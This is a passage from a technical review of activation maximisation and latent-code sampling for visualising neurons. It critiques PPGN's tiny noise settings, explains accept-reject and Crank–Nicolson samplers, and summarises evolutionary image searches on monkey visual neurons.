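Nguyen and colleagues varied the noise and removed losses one at a time to find out which of these changes mattered. Changing the noise levels, or adding noise to only one variable, did not improve the reconstructions. A generator trained without any noise still tolerated input noise of up to 20% of the mean fc6 activation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the adversarial loss may contribute to this tolerance, because it pushes many slightly different codes towards the same realistic images.

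Removing the adversarial loss blurred the images. Image quality improved after removing only the new loss on fc6 codes, which left the three losses used to train the DGN-AM generator: the pixel, pool5 feature and adversarial losses. None of these directly compares $E(G(h))$ with $h$, but the encoder computes fc6 from pool5, so an image with the right pool5 features also has the right fc6 code.

Noiseless Joint PPGN-h uses this generator with $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3) = (10^{-5}, 1, 10^{-17})$ and gave the best images of all the variants. Its chain moved slightly more slowly than Joint PPGN-h's but much faster than DGN-AM's. Nguyen and colleagues ran DGN-AM with $(0, 1, 10^{-17})$ for comparison, so it differed from Noiseless Joint PPGN-h only in lacking the correction $E(G(h)) - h$. This is their clearest evidence that the learned prior makes the search move, although they judged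 the movement by eye from chains for two classes.

They also varied $\epsilon_1$ alone for the class "planetarium", starting each chain from the code of a real image. At $\epsilon_1 = 0$ the chain did not move between different images. With values from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ it moved from one planetarium to another. The code published with the paper, Evolving AI Lab's *Plug and Play Generative Networks* (2016), describes the results at $10^{-3}$ as more abstract in style. At $10^{-1}$ the prior overwhelmed the class gradient, and the chain moved among generic images that did not necessarily show a planetarium. The researchers chose $10^{-5}$ because it gave the best combination of quality and variety for many classes.

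### Volcanoes and a face detector

To show the variety within one class, Nguyen and colleagues ran ten chains of 200 steps each for "volcano". They discarded every image that the classifier gave a probability below 0.97 and picked 400 of the rest at random. The images showed dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one peak or two, above forests or glaciers, under skies from midday blue to black. The same procedure for "pool table" produced tables with green, blue and red felt in differently furnished rooms.

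These 400 images are far from independent, because they come from only ten starting codes and successive images in a chain resemble each other. Even if each chain kept to a single composition, the images could still show ten compositions. For five other classes, including "snail" and "harvester", the researchers therefore ran many separate chains and showed only the last image from each. That avoids the correlation within chains, but it tests whether different starts lead to different images rather than whether one chain can move between them.

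The same search works for hidden neurons. Earlier research had identified neuron 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer as a face detector. For this neuron, ten chains of 200 steps produced human faces from several angles, with and without hats, as well as masks and dog faces. Some images showed the front of a house with windows resembling eye sockets. Another contained something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A search that returned only one human face would not have shown that the neuron also responds to buildings. Knowing about such responses could help predict when a network will make mistakes.

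For a hidden neuron, the 0.97 threshold applies to the softmax over all 256 channels at its position. If every other channel were at zero, the neuron would need an activation of about 9 to reach 0.97, and more if other channels were active:

$$\frac{e^a}{e^a + 255} \ge 0.97 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a \ge \log\frac{0.97 \times 255}{0.03} \approx 9.0$$

This calculation assumes that activations cannot be negative. The house fronts therefore excited the neuron, but the threshold alone doesn't show whether they excited it as strongly as faces. Measuring the neuron's response to photographs of houses would be a simple check.

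A learned prior also doesn't rule out fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, the search could produce a red car or a blue one on request. But for some captions it found unrecognisable images that the captioning network still scored highly.

### Measurements against real images and AC-GAN

Nguyen and colleagues reported numerical results only for the noiseless variant. They compared it with ImageNet photographs and with AC-GAN, a 2016 generator that Odena, Olah and Shlens trained to produce images of a requested class. AC-GAN produced 128-by-128-pixel images, so Nguyen and colleagues also shrank their images to that size.

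| Images | Pixels per side | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Classes above the variety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, shrunk | 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | not reported | not reported | 847 of 1,000 |

Inception accuracy is the share of images that a separate classifier, Google's Inception network, assigns to the intended class. The Inception score is higher if that classifier is confident about each image and its answers vary across the set. MS-SSIM measures the structural similarity between pairs of images from the same class, so a lower value means more variety. The last column gives the number of classes whose images are more varied, by MS-SSIM, than those in the least varied class of real photographs.

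The accuracy of 59.6% is good evidence that most of the images are not merely fooling AlexNet, because the search never used Inception. It is weaker evidence that the images look realistic, because both classifiers learned from ImageNet and may easily recognize an image that exaggerates the typical features of a class.

The results for variety are less favourable. Nguyen and colleagues call 829 and 847 similar, but these figures come from images of different sizes. At the same size, PPGN passes the threshold for 770 classes and AC-GAN for 847. The threshold is also lenient, because a class only has to be more varied than the least varied class in ImageNet. The average similarity is 0.23, clearly higher than the 0.10 for photographs. The researchers also compared 60 random generated volcanoes with 60 random photographs and found the generated set much less diverse.

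MS-SSIM cannot measure whether each kind of image appears in the right proportion. The researchers also did not report MS-SSIM scores for DGN-AM or the other variants, so there is no measurement of how much variety the learned prior added.

### Noise too small to sample with

Nguyen and colleagues describe PPGN as an approximate form of Langevin sampling. This description is doubtful because the best variant never rejects a step and adds noise with a standard deviation of only $10^{-17}$.

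Leaving out the reject step is common. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports that most researchers find they can ignore it if the steps are small enough. But here the steps are enormous relative to the noise. In a Langevin step with noise of $10^{-17}$, the multiplier on the gradient should be half the square of the noise, or $5 \times 10^{-35}$, but the class gradient has a multiplier of 1.

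A correct reject step would refuse nearly all such moves, because acceptance also depends on how likely the chain is to make the reverse move. After an uphill step with almost no noise, the chain has practically no chance of stepping back. It would have been possible to approximate this check. Alain and Bengio estimate the ratio of the probabilities at two points by adding up a denoiser's corrections along the line between them. They used this in a simpler sampler that proposes purely random moves, and its samples closely resembled the original data, which lay near a curve in ten dimensions.

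The effect of the tiny noise can also be expressed as a temperature. A chain at temperature $T$ samples from the target raised to the power $1/T$, so at $T = 1$ it samples from the target itself and at lower temperatures it concentrates on the peaks. At $T = 1$, a step of size $\delta$ along the gradient requires noise of standard deviation $\sqrt{2\delta}$. As *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* explains, temperature multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{T}$. With $\delta = \epsilon_2 = 1$,

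$$\sqrt{2T} = 10^{-17} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = 5 \times 10^{-35}$$

This figure is calculated from the published settings; the paper does not report it. It implies a target distribution in which the classifier's probability is raised to the power $2 \times 10^{34}$. If the classifier's probabilities for two codes differed by one part in $10^{33}$, the better code would be nearly 500 million times as likely, other things being equal. No classifier can compute probabilities that precisely, so in practice the procedure is optimisation.

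Rounding removes most of the remaining noise. Neural networks commonly run on 32-bit numbers, which are about $10^{-7}$ apart near 1, so adding $10^{-17}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Noise of that size changes a code value only if the value is below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Many fc6 values are exactly zero, and the noise does change those, but the generator's first layer adds them to thousands of other values, where a contribution of $10^{-17}$ normally disappears. Ordinary rounding errors are billions of times larger. Even 64-bit numbers would lose noise of this size on most code values above about 0.2. Without any rounding, 200 steps of noise would shift a code value by only about $1.4 \times 10^{-16}$.

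Nguyen and colleagues tried noise levels of $10^{-1}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-9}$, $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-17}$, and kept the smallest. They report that more noise often made the images worse without necessarily making the chain faster, which they think is to be expected because the generator was trained without noise. By the same arithmetic, however, noise of $10^{-9}$ is lost to rounding when added to 32-bit code values above about 0.03, so the three lowest settings differ very little in the noise that reaches the image.

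The other variants don't clearly qualify as samplers either. PPGN-h has noise of $10^{-5}$, which gives a temperature of $5 \times 10^{-11}$. The researchers scaled down the gradient multiplier $\epsilon_1$ and the noise $\epsilon_3$ by the same factor, which lowers the temperature. To keep the temperature constant, the multiplier should shrink with the square of the noise.

Joint PPGN-h uses much more noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for the code, but the effect depends on where the program adds it. In describing PPGN-h, Nguyen and colleagues treat adding noise to the code as equivalent to adding it just before the denoising pass. This is essentially true if $\epsilon_1 = 1$, because each step then replaces the code with its reconstruction. If $\epsilon_1$ is $10^{-5}$, adding noise before the pass changes the next code by at most about a hundred-thousandth of the noise's size. Noise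 added directly to the code would build up to about 14 per value over 200 steps, more than the mean activation of about 10, unless the class gradient counteracted it.

### The defence of separate multipliers

Nguyen and colleagues give several reasons for setting the multipliers separately. They took the idea of skipping the reject step from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which estimates each gradient from a random subset of the data. Choosing the subset adds randomness, so the usual link between step size and noise no longer holds. Changing the ratio of gradient to noise is also equivalent to changing the temperature, and setting it by hand lets the user trade variety against quality. In their experience, separate multipliers gave better results, perhaps because they made up for the missing reject step.

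The argument about random subsets applies poorly to this search because the generator, encoder and classifier are all fixed, and each gradient comes from a single code rather than a subset of training data. The same code always gives the same gradient unless something inside the networks is random.

The temperature argument is correct if both gradients have the same multiplier. Here the class gradient's multiplier is 100,000 times that of the prior's correction, which changes the balance between them as well as the temperature. The practical argument, that the settings produced good and varied images, is the strongest of the three. It is a reason to use the settings for visualisation, but it doesn't make the results samples from the intended distribution.

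Later researchers also separated the noise from the step size, though much less drastically. *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (2020) does so to speed up a slow sampler, with noise of 0.01. *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (2022) combines a step size of 1 with noise of 0.005, which corresponds to a temperature of about $10^{-5}$. In a similar case, *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) identified an error in how a method for learning behaviour from demonstrations scaled its noise. With small steps, the gradient dominated, and the researchers believed the method was closer to gradient descent than to true Langevin sampling.

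### What could produce the variety instead

On a web page about the paper, the researchers call the fast mixing "a bit weird and surprising" and say that they tuned the ratios by hand. If the added noise hardly matters, the variety must come from something else.

The search can find varied images only if the generator can produce them. Nguyen and colleagues argue that training a generator to reconstruct every training photograph from its code discourages it from dropping whole kinds of image, as generators trained only against a discriminator often do. But DGN-AM used the same kind of generator and also started from random codes, and its searches still ended on similar images. The correction $E(G(h)) - h$ must therefore contribute to the variety.

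This correction may not behave like the gradient of a fixed function. Each pass from code to image and back loses some information, which the generator replaces with plausible detail, so repeated passes could carry the code steadily away from its starting point. The chain with $\epsilon_1 = 10^{-1}$ supports this explanation. It moved from one generic image to another with noise of only $10^{-17}$, whereas a search that climbed a fixed log-probability in small steps would have reached a peak and stopped. However, the class gradient was still present and may have kept disturbing the code.

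With the default $\epsilon_1$ of $10^{-5}$, the correction is too weak to move the code far. Even if it were as large as the mean activation of about 10 before scaling, it would shift each value by only 0.02 in 200 steps. Most of the movement would have to come from the class gradient, which almost vanishes once the classifier is nearly certain. Even a very weak correction could then begin to dominate. It might pull the code away until the classifier became less confident, and the class gradient would then push it back, perhaps to a different place. The published multipliers may not fully determine how far the code moves, because Evolving AI Lab also lists learning rates as settings that users can tune.

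Large steps may also contribute to the variety. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that, for certain functions with structure at several scales, gradient descent with a large fixed step keeps moving instead of settling at a minimum. The points it visits follow a statistical distribution even though the procedure contains no randomness. DGN-AM stalled with the same $\epsilon_2$ but without the prior's correction, so large steps alone cannot explain the variety.

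Running the noiseless variant ($\epsilon_3 = 0$) from the same starting codes, with deterministic arithmetic, would test the role of the noise. If the images were just as varied, the added noise would be irrelevant to their variety. Repeating the run with different step sizes would then show how much of the variety depends on overshooting.

### Later priors and samplers

*Updating the generator in PPGN-h with gradients flowing through the encoder* (Pakdaman, 2018) extends the noiseless variant by adding discriminators trained to distinguish the codes of real images from those of generated ones. Pakdaman found the approach viable but tested it only on handwritten digits.

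Later work on restoring damaged images strengthened the theory behind denoiser-based sampling. In *Bayesian imaging using Plug & Play priors*, Laumont, De Bortoli and colleagues (2021) note that earlier schemes of this type sometimes failed to converge, and they describe convergence as an open question, especially for neural-network denoisers whose corrections do not form a true gradient. Their method ties the noise to the step size, and they prove that it converges under realistic conditions on the denoiser. It approximately samples from a slightly smoothed version of the intended distribution. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) addresses the remaining error from learning on noisy data. Its sampler adds noise and then moves only halfway to the denoised point. In tests it did almost as well as a Langevin sampler that used the exact gradient with the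 same step size.

Neither change guarantees that a chain will cross between distant modes. Better models of the codes have also appeared since PPGN-h. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a denoiser on the internal activations of language models at every noise level from none to pure noise, whereas PPGN-h used only one level. The denoiser can then generate new activation vectors by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

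## Sampling codes whose distribution is known

PPGN had to learn the gradient of its prior because the fc6 codes of photographs follow no known formula. Many other generators avoid this problem. Their designers draw every training code $z$ from a standard normal distribution, in which each number is independent and has mean 0 and variance 1. The prior is then exact:

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \nabla \log p(z) = -z$$

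PPGN-h estimated this gradient with a network of seven hidden layers. Here it is just the code with its sign reversed.

### A target with an adjustable strength

To study a neuron, a program can weight each code by how strongly its image excites the neuron:

$$\pi(z) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, a(G(z)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2\right)$$

The strength $\beta$ sets how much the activation influences the sampling. At $\beta = 0$, the samples are the generator's ordinary images. If $a$ is a classifier's log-probability for a class and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the posterior over latent codes for that class.

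The formula leaves out a constant, but a program can compute exactly how much more probable one code is than another. This was not possible with PPGN's codes.

Activations have no natural scale, so $\beta = 1$ may be strong for one neuron and negligible for another. Suppose a neuron's activations on the generator's ordinary images are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_a$. Weighting by $e^{\beta a}$ then raises their average by $\beta\sigma_a^2$ and leaves their spread unchanged. With $\beta = 3/\sigma_a$, about 0.1% of ordinary images excite the neuron at least as much as the average image from the weighted distribution, so filtering ordinary images is still practical. With $\beta = 6/\sigma_a$, only about one in a billion does, and a more efficient sampler is needed.

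### The most probable code is not a typical one

The squared length of a 512-number code is the sum of the squares of 512 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This sum averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so typical codes lie in a thin shell around the origin, with lengths close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ and almost always between 20 and 25.

The density is highest at the centre of the shell, $z = 0$, where it is about $10^{111}$ times as high as at a typical code. Yet the chance of drawing a code less than half the typical length is below $10^{-70}$, because the region near the centre has so little volume. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable result of 512 tosses is all heads, but even that result is too unlikely to occur in practice.

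Suppose, for example, that the activation is $a = w \cdot z$, where $w$ has length 1, and that $\beta$ is 5. The most probable code is $5w$, which has length 5 and activation 5. Samples from the same target also have an average activation of 5, but their length is about 23.2. This is because the most probable code is zero in the 511 directions that don't affect the neuron, while samples have ordinary random values there. Those directions may control the background, lighting or pose, so these features can vary between samples.

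Nguyen and colleagues describe a penalty on the code as part of the standard generator method. The figure of 22.6 doesn't apply to fc6 codes, but a length penalty on normally distributed codes pulls the search towards codes that the generator almost never received in training. Dropping the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) warns that plain maximisation over a generator's input noise tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring regions and degrade the images. *NoiseTilt* (2026) likewise treats the shell of typical noise as the region in which a pretrained diffusion model works properly.

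One partial remedy is to fix the code's length at 22.6, much as Erhan and colleagues fixed the size of their images. But a code with one value of 22.6 and 511 zeros has the right length and still looks nothing like a sample from a normal distribution. The search also still optimises the code rather than sampling it.

### Langevin steps and the accept-reject correction

For a neuron, the Langevin update is

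$$z' = z + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(-z + \beta\,\nabla_z a(G(z))\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,n$$

where $n$ is a vector of fresh standard normal numbers. The step size $\epsilon$ determines the amount of noise, so there is no separate multiplier to tune.

As Yoon, Min and colleagues explain in *Ψ-Sampler* (2025), a chain that accepts every such step settles on a slightly wrong distribution, because finite steps only approximate a continuous process. At $\beta = 0$, the variance of each number in the code settles at $1/(1-\epsilon/4)$ instead of 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the variance is 1.0025, which hardly matters. With $\epsilon = 1$ it is 1.33, and a 512-number code has a typical length of 26.1, well outside the shell.

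The accept-reject correction, also known as the Metropolis–Hastings step, removes this error. It treats $z'$ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

$$\alpha(z, z') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(z')\,q(z \mid z')}{\pi(z)\,q(z' \mid z)}\right)$$

where $q(z' \mid z)$ is the density with which the sampler proposes $z'$ from $z$. After a rejection, the chain stays at $z$ and counts that code again. Only the ratio of the two target values matters, so the unknown constant cancels.

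To see why this works, multiply the density at $z$ by the density of proposing $z'$ and the probability of accepting it:

$$\pi(z)\,q(z' \mid z)\,\alpha(z, z') = \min\big(\pi(z)\,q(z' \mid z),\; \pi(z')\,q(z \mid z')\big)$$

Swapping $z$ and $z'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so under the target distribution the chain moves from $z$ to $z'$ as often as from $z'$ to $z$. A chain that has reached the target distribution therefore keeps it. If the proposals can eventually reach every code, the chain's long-run proportions match the target distribution for any step size.

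However, the guarantee does not limit how many steps the chain may need. A chain may spend a million steps in one mode before crossing to another, and the correction does not speed this up.

Yoon and colleagues also report that the correction rejects most Langevin proposals when the code has 65,536 numbers, the size of the input to the image generator FLUX. A simpler proposal, which adds noise of standard deviation 0.1 to every number in the code, shows why. The noise nearly always lengthens the code and so moves it out of the shell. When $\beta = 0$, the chain accepts about 26% of these proposals with 512 numbers and about one in $10^{37}$ with 65,536.

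### The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson proposal

The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson proposal shrinks the code just enough to make room for the noise:

$$z' = \sqrt{1-s^2}\;z + s\,n, \qquad 0 < s \le 1$$

If $z$ is standard normal, each number in $z'$ has variance $(1-s^2)+s^2 = 1$, so $z'$ is standard normal too, however many numbers the code contains. The prior cancels out of the acceptance formula, which leaves

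$$\alpha(z, z') = \min\left(1,\; e^{\beta\,[a(G(z')) - a(G(z))]}\right)$$

The chain always accepts an image that excites the neuron more and sometimes accepts one that excites it less. The full algorithm is short and needs no gradients:

```
given: generator G, condition network, target neuron,
       strength β, step s, warm-up length W, total length T, spacing k

z <- random code, every number drawn from N(0, 1)
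a <- activation of the target neuron for the image G(z)
for t = 1 to T:
    n  <- random code, every number drawn from N(0, 1)
    z' <- sqrt(1 - s^2) * z + s * n
    a' <- activation of the target neuron for the image G(z')
    u  <- random number between 0 and 1
    if u < exp(β * (a' - a)):
        z <- z' and a <- a'
    if t <= W:
        every 100 steps, raise s if the chain accepts too often
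        and lower it if the chain accepts too rarely
    else, every k steps:
        save G(z)
```

In *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Hosseini and Huang (2026) use this sampler on the codes of an image generator. During the first fifth of the run, they tune the step size until the chain accepts about 30% of proposals, and then leave it fixed.

The number of steps needed now depends on $\beta$ rather than on the length of the code. In the example with $a = w \cdot z$ and $\beta = 5$, a step of $s = 0.4$ gives an acceptance rate of about 31% in any number of dimensions. To keep this rate when $\beta$ doubles, $s$ must be halved. The chain then needs roughly four times as many steps to cover the same distance, because it moves as a random walk.

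Yoon and colleagues add the gradient of the score to the proposal, which moves the chain towards higher-scoring images, and keep the accept-reject correction. On three image-generation tasks, this gave higher scores than ordinary Langevin sampling with or without the correction. They used the sampled codes only as starting points for further guidance during denoising, so the scores reflect both the sampling and the guidance.

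A neuron that outputs zero for most images is difficult for all these samplers. Where the activation is zero, its gradient is usually zero too, so the chain samples ordinary images until it reaches one that activates the neuron by chance. Using the neuron's value before the cut-off at zero gives the chain a gradient to follow.

### Discriminator driven latent sampling

Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, sampled normal codes to improve a generator's images, not to study a neuron. They used the discriminator from the generator's own training, which still holds information about how generated images differ from real ones. Their energy function, which is lower for more probable codes, is

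$$E(z) = -\log p(z) - d(G(z))$$

where $d$ is the discriminator's raw score for "real". With normal codes, this is the neuron target with $\beta = 1$ and the discriminator's output as the target neuron.

They prove that codes drawn in proportion to $e^{-E(z)}$ produce images with exactly the distribution of the training data if the discriminator is the best possible one and the generator can produce everything in the data. The best discriminator's score satisfies $e^{d(x)} = p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_G(x)$, so weighting the generator's distribution by $e^{d(x)}$ turns it into that of the data.

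The first test of the method used a five-by-five grid of narrow Gaussians. The generator alone covered 24.8 of the 25 modes on average, but only 70% of its samples fell within four standard deviations of a centre. Latent sampling raised this share to 98% and left the coverage at 24.8. The test shows that the sampler removes bad samples between modes, but it is weak evidence about mixing because the generator already covered nearly every mode.

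On CIFAR-10, latent sampling raised the Inception score of an existing generator, SN-GAN, from 8.22 to 9.09, then the best result for a generator without class labels. FID improved from 21.7 to 15.4. The chains ran for up to 1,000 Langevin steps with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and noise of 0.1. This noise equals $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, the correct amount for sampling, unlike PPGN's $10^{-17}$, although Che and colleagues also left out the accept-reject correction. Each chain started from a fresh random code, so the final images could vary even if no chain moved between modes.

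### Training a network to draw the codes

Outsourced diffusion sampling, from Venkatraman and colleagues, replaces the chain with a trained network. The network is a small diffusion model that starts from pure noise and reaches a code $z$ in 25 steps. The image generator stays frozen. For each path $\tau$ that the network takes to a code, training reduces the loss

$$\left(\log \frac{Z\; p_F(\tau)}{\tilde\pi(z)\; p_B(\tau \mid z)}\right)^2$$

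Here $p_F(\tau)$ is the probability density of the network taking the path $\tau$, and $p_B(\tau \mid z)$ is the density of a fixed noising process retracing that path from $z$. $\tilde\pi(z)$ is the target density without its normalizing constant, and $Z$ is a learned estimate of that constant. If the loss is zero for every path, the network samples codes from the target distribution in the limit of very small steps. Training uses only the value of $\tilde\pi$, not its gradient.

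They tested the method by sampling each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from two generators trained without labels. One was SN-GAN, and the other was a flow-matching model, a relative of diffusion models that turns noise into an image without adding further randomness. They raised the classifier's probability to the fourth power ($\beta = 4$) because its predictions were otherwise too soft to separate the classes clearly. They compared the network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the code a random velocity, follows the resulting path with several gradient steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint.

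| Generator | Numbers in code | Sampler | Average log-probability of class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN-GAN | 128 | None | −5.37 | 97.1 |
| SN-GAN | 128 | HMC | −3.26 | 75.3 |
| SN-GAN | 128 | Trained network | −3.84 | 68.1 |
| Flow matching | 3,072 | None | −5.88 | 84.8 |
| Flow matching | 3,072 | HMC | −2.80 | 46.7 |
| Flow matching | 3,072 | Trained network | −3.35 | 34.3 |

HMC and the network had the same target, so perfect samplers would have had the same average log-probability. The gap means at least one did not reach the target. The network's advantage in FID may arise partly because the researchers took 90 related samples from each HMC chain. A method that retrains the flow-matching model itself, using the classifier's gradient, reached a much better FID of 19.5.

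On faces, HMC did much worse than the network, which Venkatraman and colleagues attribute to poor modes and high barriers. Their settings suggest that the chains were also too short. With StyleGAN3, each proposal consisted of five steps of size 0.005. After 1,000 proposals, a code would still have a correlation of about 0.73 with its starting value in any direction that does not affect the score. Such a chain can climb a nearby peak but has little time to explore others. Larger steps may not have been possible, however, because Venkatraman and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100, which makes the target very steep.

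Training the network for one CIFAR-10 class took about five hours on an A100 graphics processor, after which each draw takes little compute and is independent of the others. At that rate, the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer would take about 1,280 hours, unless one network could be trained for all of them. A trained sampler can also miss a mode that it didn't find during training. To reduce this risk, Venkatraman and colleagues reused stored samples and raised $\beta$ gradually from 2 to 4.

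*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) also trains a network to draw codes from a weighted distribution without using gradients of the score. Its network takes 2.2 to 2.6 times as much computation per image as the generator. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains a much simpler network that corrects a random code in one step. In a toy test with four modes and two conditions, this network reached average scores of 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.90 and 0.83 for optimising each code separately. This is weaker evidence that the method produces a representative set of images, because high average scores don't show that the modes appear in the right proportions.

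### Stronger conditions and slower chains

Some of the most detailed measurements of latent chains come from inverse problems, in which researchers infer a hidden cause from indirect observations. The fit to these observations replaces the neuron's activation.

Hosseini and Huang trained a generator on handwritten digits, using codes of 64 numbers. They treated a picture of a "3" as a map of how easily fluid flows through a material, simulated the pressure at 300 points, and tried to recover the picture from noisy readings. With 20% noise, a Crank–Nicolson chain of 200,000 steps produced 3s, 8s, 2s and 5s, all compatible with the readings. This is good evidence that a latent chain can cross between visibly different modes. With 10% noise the chain converged more slowly, and they ran it for a million steps. Halving the noise quadruples the weight on fitting the readings, much like quadrupling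 $\beta$.

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *Disentangled Deep Priors for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, ran HMC on two heat-flow problems and reported the effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples that would give equally precise averages. With 34 imprecise sensors and a 52-number code, 3,000 samples had an effective sample size of 1,046. With 202 precise sensors, the same number of samples had an effective sample size of 66, even though the code had only 20 numbers. Ganguli and Constantinescu attribute the drop to the precise readings, which confine the chain to a narrow region and force it to take small steps.

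They also compared their generator, which ties some code values to known physical quantities, with an ordinary one. On the first problem, the ordinary generator's effective sample size was only 150 with a fixed path length. When the sampler set the path length automatically, the ordinary generator reached 2,519 and theirs reached 2,144. Much of their generator's apparent advantage therefore came from the fixed path length suiting it better.

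A chain can also have a high effective sample size when it has missed a mode. The calculation uses only the codes that the chain has visited, so moving freely within one mode is enough to produce a high value.

### Samplers on neurons

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, used sampling to visualise neurons, but they sampled pixels rather than codes. They weighted images by $e^{a/T}$, so $1/T$ plays the role of $\beta$, and used a discriminator, retrained during the run, to favour realistic images. When the discriminator's influence was strong, the chain stayed with one kind of image, so they weakened that influence while exploring. They write that their sampler is guaranteed to explore the whole distribution, but this guarantee doesn't apply to their program, which rescales some gradients, adds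 momentum and never rejects a step.

Among the studies that sample normally distributed codes, Venkatraman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test is closest to activation maximization because its target is a classifier's output for a class. Che and colleagues targeted a discriminator, and the two inverse-problem studies targeted physical measurements. None of the four studies reports sampling codes for a hidden neuron.

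Sampling for a hidden neuron could be harder than sampling for a class. The face detector that Nguyen and colleagues studied also responded to house fronts, and a generator may place faces and houses far apart in code space. Researchers could check whether chains move between the two by starting some from faces and others from houses. If none did, the share of faces in the results would depend on the starting codes, and researchers could learn nothing about the neuron from it.

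## Searching codes without gradients, for biological neurons and closed models

An electrode in a monkey's visual cortex can record how often a neuron fires in response to an image, but no one can backpropagate that response through the brain to the pixels. A classifier available only through an online interface poses the same problem, because users see its scores but can't compute their gradients. The Crank–Nicolson sampler needs no gradients, but Hosseini and Huang ran their chains for at least 200,000 steps. A typical session with a monkey allows only 1,000 to 3,000 images in 20 to 40 minutes, according to *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (Wang and Ponce, 2022).

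### Why a short code helps

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one input number at a time and measure the response. For a CaffeNet-sized image, a single step takes 154,588 measurements, or about 11 hours at four images per second. For a code of 4,096 numbers, a step takes 17 minutes, which is still too slow. Practical methods therefore change all the numbers at random and favour the changes that raise the response.

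A simple case shows how much the length of the code matters. Suppose that the response is noiseless and changes linearly with $d$ input numbers. A program tries $n$ random changes and averages them, weighting each by its effect on the response. The cosine of the angle between this average and the true gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}$$

With 40 images, the cosine is 0.016 for pixels and 0.098 for the code. Most of the movement is random in both cases, but random movement in the code does not show up as static in the image.

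The number of useful directions is even smaller. In earlier work on the geometry of generators, Wang and Ponce restricted the search to the 500 directions that change the image most, without lowering the highest activations of AlexNet units. With $d = 500$, the cosine for 40 images rises to 0.27.

The representation matters too. The evolutionary searches for fooling images usually reached much higher confidence with regular patterns than with independently mutated pixels.

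### The evolutionary loop

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, combined the fc6 generator used in DGN-AM with a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. Earlier researchers had used genetic algorithms to evolve three-dimensional shapes for neurons. The generator added colours, textures and a much wider range of forms. The method, called XDREAM, works as follows:

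```
codes <- 40 codes whose images are blurry grey textures
repeat for up to 250 generations:
    for each code:
        show its image for 100 ms
        response <- firing rate 70 to 200 ms after the image appears,
                    minus the background rate
    keep the 10 codes with the strongest responses
    repeat 30 times:
        pick two parents, favouring codes with strong responses
        child <- a mix of the parents' numbers, 75% from one, 25% from the other
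        for each number in the child, with probability 0.25:
            add random noise of standard deviation 0.75
    codes <- the 10 kept codes and the 30 children
```

Recombination can combine useful features from two images, and keeping the ten best codes prevents a bad round of mutations from erasing earlier progress. The researchers also showed reference images throughout each session, so that they could tell whether a stronger response came from a better image or from a general change in the neuron's responsiveness.

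### Results in monkeys and artificial networks

Many neurons in the inferotemporal cortex respond to complex objects such as faces. Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments on this region in six macaques. Responses to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of them, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal. Responses to the reference images stayed roughly stable.

The strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural reference image in 24 of 46 experiments, and lower in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference. In an additional test of one site, the best stimulus was a photograph of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown, whom the monkey saw daily. The photograph evoked about four more spikes per second than the evolved images.

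The researchers checked the method in the primary visual cortex (V1) of a seventh monkey, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles. The angles in the evolved images had an average correlation of 0.59 with the neurons' responses to striped patterns at different angles. This is good evidence that the search can recover a known property, although it comes from only four recording sites.

The natural-image sets contained at most 2,550 pictures, so a better photograph may well exist. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) used artificial networks to make a much larger comparison. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs gave an activation of 30.7, and the best of all 1.4 million gave 40.6. A search that showed the network 10,000 generated images reached 72.4.

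They repeated the test on seven networks, with 100 units in each of four layers per network. In 26 of the 28 layers, the evolved images gave significantly higher activations than the best ImageNet photographs. The exceptions were the earliest layers tested in two of the Inception networks.

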